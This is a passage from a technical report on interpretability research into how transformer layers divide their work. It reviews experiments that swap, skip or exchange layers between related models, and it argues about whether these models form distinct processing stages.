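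Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many middle layers at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. (The BERT tests included some fine-tuning after the change, but the Llama tests did not.) On average over several benchmarks, the changes ranked as follows, from least to most harmful:

1. running the middle layers side by side on the same input, averaging their outputs, and feeding the average back in, for three rounds
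2. running them in random order
3. running them in reverse order
4. running them side by side only once
5. skipping them
6. replacing them all with copies of the centre layer

Skipping the layers hurt performance more than reversing their order, so a layer can contribute something useful even when it runs out of order. But replacing layers with copies of the centre layer soon reduced the models to guessing, so the layers are not interchangeable. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the centre layer pushed the activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. *No Free Swap* (2026) also distinguishes exchanging two layers from replacing one with the other, and finds that the two tests can give very different results.

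Layer order mattered most for mathematical and other reasoning problems. In one example, Llama 2 with its middle layers run in parallel correctly set up the calculation 42 × 3 but gave 142 as the result.

### Why a harmless swap is compatible with stages

Let f and g stand for what two successive layers add to the residual stream h. In the normal order, the result is

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

and after a swap it is

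h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)).

When two layers are swapped, both still add something, and only their inputs differ. Suppose the input h is 1, the first layer adds 10% of its input and the second always adds 0.2. The normal result is 1.3 and the swapped result is 1.32. Deleting the first layer gives 1.2, and deleting the second gives 1.1. A swap therefore does less damage than a deletion when layers make small and fairly independent changes.

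Order matters when one layer binds tokens together and the next learns from them. Suppose one layer copies the label 4 next to the input 2, and the next layer multiplies the two to get 8. If the layers are swapped, the multiplying layer has no label to use and adds nothing, so the swap does as much harm as deleting that layer. The experiments rule out the possibility that most middle layers form a strict sequence of unique steps, each dependent on the step just below it, because every swap in such a sequence would cause a failure like this.

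Results from swapping neighbouring layers do not rule out stages that are many layers wide. In a 32-layer network with two 16-layer stages, 30 of the 31 possible swaps are within a stage. The other swap moves one layer from each stage by one position and leaves the remaining 30 layers in place.

Moving larger blocks is a better test of broad stages. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) also found that swapping single layers made little difference except at the input. But swapping blocks of eight layers in the middle of an ordinary model reduced its performance to the level of guessing. Models that started training with few layers and gained more along the way still did better than guessing after this change, and they lost relatively little when the swapped blocks had four layers or fewer. How much the order matters therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

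Lad and colleagues propose four stages for language models. The first combines neighbouring tokens into words and names, the second builds features, the third turns them into candidates for the next token, and the last sharpens the prediction. They support this mainly with measurements of normal runs. For example, early layers attend most to the previous five tokens, and the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction until about halfway through the layers. They call the boundaries fuzzy and say that several stages can run at once. The first two stages would count as preparation in this report's sense. None is specifically a learning stage, since the tests used ordinary text and averaged over all kinds of tokens.

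### What the upper half contributes

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer depends on the ones before it. They worked mostly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten mathematical word problems. They skipped one layer, ran the rest of the network, and compared what each later layer added with what it had added when no layer was skipped. If a layer normally adds (3, 4) and now adds (3, 0), the difference has length 4 and the original has length 5, so the relative change is 4/5, or 0.8.

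Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what the later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers above it, though it changed the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper layers refine the prediction largely independently of one another.

This does not look like an iterative learning procedure. If the layers ran gradient descent or Newton's method, each would improve the previous layer's estimate, so skipping one should change what the later ones do. Attention heads that read stored labels in parallel, as in the sentence-labelling circuit, would fit the result better. But the model may not use the same procedure for word problems as for labelled examples, so the result doesn't rule out iterative learning from labelled examples.

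A second test gives more support for a preparation stage. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at the tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. In this test, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. This means the model has mostly computed what later tokens take from earlier ones by the middle of the network. We would expect this if the model finished preparing context examples by then, since they always come before the query. Repeating the test on labelled examples, skipping layers only at the examples' tokens, would show directly where their preparation ends.

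The layers that mattered for later tokens had about the same average depth at every difficulty level in a set of mathematics problems, and regardless of how many facts a question required. This is further evidence against a strict sequence in which each layer performs one step.

Some layers did depend directly on particular earlier ones, not always close by, in a pattern that could come from circuits like induction heads. Swapping two neighbouring layers would leave the order of a more distant pair intact, which is another reason a circuit with two ordered steps can survive the swapping tests.

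Most protein models in *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) showed a similar difference between early and late layers, so the difference is not specific to human language. ESM3 was an exception, because skipping layers in its first half also had relatively little effect.

### Moving stored rules between related models

Deleting a layer removes everything it does, so exchanging layers between two models that differ in a known way is a more specific test. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, exchanged layers between a model that reads rules in its prompt and a later version that has stored the rules in its weights.

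The task is to translate a string of letters in five steps, each with its own phrasebook. Each step moves the first letter to the end of the string, then uses the phrasebook to replace each pair of letters with another pair. For example, A B C D first becomes B C D A. If the phrasebook turns B C into f e and D A into g h, the result is f e g h, which is the input to the next step.

Zhu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, with a new set of phrasebooks in every prompt, so it had to read the rules instead of memorising them. The model produced only filler tokens before the answer, so it could not write down the intermediate strings. They then continued training on one fixed set of phrasebooks, leaving more and more rules out of the prompt until the model could translate without them.

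To find where the first model uses each phrasebook, the researchers changed ten of its rules and looked for the first layer whose activations changed. For phrasebooks used in later steps, the first change appeared in a later layer. Changing rules that the translation did not need had almost no effect, so the phrasebooks' positions in the prompt do not fully explain this order.

They then replaced a block of layers in the first model with the same layers from the second, and left one phrasebook out of the prompt. If the combined model still translated correctly, the new block must have supplied the missing rules. For each phrasebook, a few layers were enough, and the blocks for different phrasebooks did not overlap. Each block ended at about the layer where the first model had started to use that phrasebook (layer 17 in one case). The second model therefore seems to supply each stored rule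 at about the point where the first model read it from the prompt.

This division is much sharper than the one found by deleting or swapping layers in ordinary language models. The task favours a sharp division because its five steps must happen in a fixed order and Zhu and colleagues trained the model specifically for them. The blocks became narrower with more training. They stayed in similar places when the researchers left out rules on a different schedule, which suggests that the first model's layout determines where the second stores the rules.

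The result also complicates a simple split between lower and upper layers, because the first model starts translating before it has finished with all the rules. It starts using the rules for the fourth step after those for the third. However, Zhu and colleagues measured activations only at the filler and answer tokens. Lower layers may already have prepared all five phrasebooks at the phrasebooks' own tokens, leaving the upper layers to consult them one after another.

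### Joining a base model to its post-trained version

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, trained to continue text, into an assistant. In one common view, it mostly changes how the model expresses what it already represents. If so, the difference between the two versions should come mainly from the upper layers, which produce the answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this by joining the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. No connector was needed because both versions started from the same weights.

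In the main task, a model reads a German text and decides whether a human or an AI wrote it. Laubrock took the log-probability of the answer "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human) as the text's score. The measure of success, d′, is

d′ = √2·z(AUC)

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, and z converts this probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative value means that human texts tend to get the higher scores. The measure does not depend on how readily a model answers "KI" overall.

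The second task is to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Here d′ compares true statements with false ones and could be at most 4.15 in this test. The table shows results for Apertus 1.5 8B, which has 32 layers. The authorship results are for summaries of textbook chapters. "Tuned" means the version after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

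| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | Authorship, d′ | Negated statements, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.87 |
| Base | Tuned | 0.59 | 4.15 |
| Tuned | Base | −0.50 | 1.21 |
| Tuned | Tuned | −0.04 | 4.15 |

In the authorship task, the lower layers determined the result. The base model put the AI text first in about 62% of pairs, and the tuned model was at chance. Replacing the tuned model's first eight layers with the base model's restored the ability, even though the other 24 layers were still tuned, and the reverse swap removed it from the base model. For negated statements, fine-tuning had repaired a failure, and most of the repair came from layers above the eighth. The repair survived when the first eight layers came from the base model, but mostly disappeared when the first 12 did (d′ = 1.33) and completely disappeared when the first 16 did (d′ = −0.94). The important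 layers therefore depend on the task even within one pair of models, much as the layer where preparation ended depended on the depth of Φ in Guo and colleagues' regression networks.

The lower layers can determine the outcome even when the change concerns how the model uses a text. Laubrock used activation patching to copy activations between the two versions at layer 16. Copying the activations of the text's own tokens changed almost nothing, so the two versions represented the text in much the same way. Copying those of the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the cue for the answer, transferred the whole difference. The model therefore starts to read out the text well below the top of the network, as information from the text begins to move to later tokens. In Apertus, the text's own tokens also carried part of the difference at lower layers, so the representation had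 changed a little too.

The authorship result has several weaknesses. A model with eight tuned layers below base layers did worse than the tuned model, and one with only its first layer taken from the tuned model scored 0.73, better than either original. Combining layers can therefore create effects that neither original model has. On a control task about ordinary facts, the combined models stayed close to the originals, so exchanging layers does not disturb judgements in general. But the models were far from chance on that task, and judgements near chance are easier to disturb.

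The result also held only partly for other text and in another model. On short chat messages, eight base layers again restored the base model's level in Apertus, but reaching the tuned model's level took 16 tuned layers. In OLMo 2, which also has 32 layers, the change on the textbook summaries built up gradually over layers 1 to 14, compared with layers 3 to 8 in Apertus. Laubrock also points out that the exchange shows only that the early layers' weights are enough to transfer the difference between the models. The upper layers may still do part of the computation that turns this difference into a different answer.

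### What makes a function settle in particular layers

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, studied this in small feed-forward networks, which have no attention. Each network had to compute four unrelated nonlinear functions, one for each of four inputs. It had a separate block of layers for each input, followed by three fully connected layers. The blocks could have passed their inputs on unchanged, with the fully connected layers computing all four functions.

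To find out which part of the network computed each function, Qian and colleagues compared each block's output with the function it was supposed to help compute. If the two are linearly related, the block has already done all the nonlinear computation. One-layer blocks often left some of it to the connected layers, especially when there were more connected layers. Blocks with at least two layers did almost all of it themselves, however many connected layers followed. The network therefore learned to compute a function in the part that matched its structure, provided that part was deep enough. Qian and colleagues do not have a theoretical explanation for this.

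The representation function Φ in Guo and colleagues' task has a similar structure, because the network can compute Φ(x_i) within a single token, for example in its MLPs. But every transformer layer has both an MLP and attention, so the architecture sets no boundary between separate and shared processing. Qian and colleagues' result shows how training uses such a boundary when the designers build it in, so it is only indirect evidence that a transformer would develop one.

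In another experiment, Qian and colleagues trained fully connected networks on a task that required mixing two of the inputs either before or after applying the nonlinear functions. They added a penalty that grows with a neuron's activation and its outgoing weights, which imitates the harm done by noise in neurons. The networks then did the mixing only in the first layer when it had to come first, and only in the last when it had to come last. Even on the basic task without mixing, an ordinary penalty on large weights did not keep the four inputs separate. Sharp divisions may therefore require a penalty for spreading a function out, which ordinary transformer training lacks. With the new penalty, the number of training examples the networks needed to separate their inputs grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

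A defender of the split can reply that transformers should have gradual boundaries, because residual connections let neighbouring layers share work. One layer can add 0.3 to the residual stream, or three layers can add 0.1 each, with the same result. A penalty on squared weights, which is common in training, can favour sharing, since the penalty is 0.03 for three weights of 0.1 and 0.09 for one weight of 0.3. Lad and colleagues also suspect that residual connections encourage networks to form many short, partly redundant paths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* summarises earlier work on image networks that supports this explanation, in which networks still worked after layers were deleted only if they had residual connections. Sun and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments on transformers without residual connections, which would test the explanation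 more directly.

The reply explains why a gradual boundary is not evidence against a split, but it also means that gradual change from layer to layer, such as the steady fall in the error of Guo and colleagues' ridge predictions, is poor evidence for one. Residual connections do not remove real dependencies. Several layers can share the work of copying a label, but none of them can supply it to a lower layer that needs it earlier in the same pass.

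Sharp divisions are possible even with residual connections. The rules in Zhu and colleagues' study ended up in separate blocks of an ordinary Llama model, and some of Guo and colleagues' runs separated preparation from learning much more clearly than others. In both cases, the task required one computation to finish before another could use its result.
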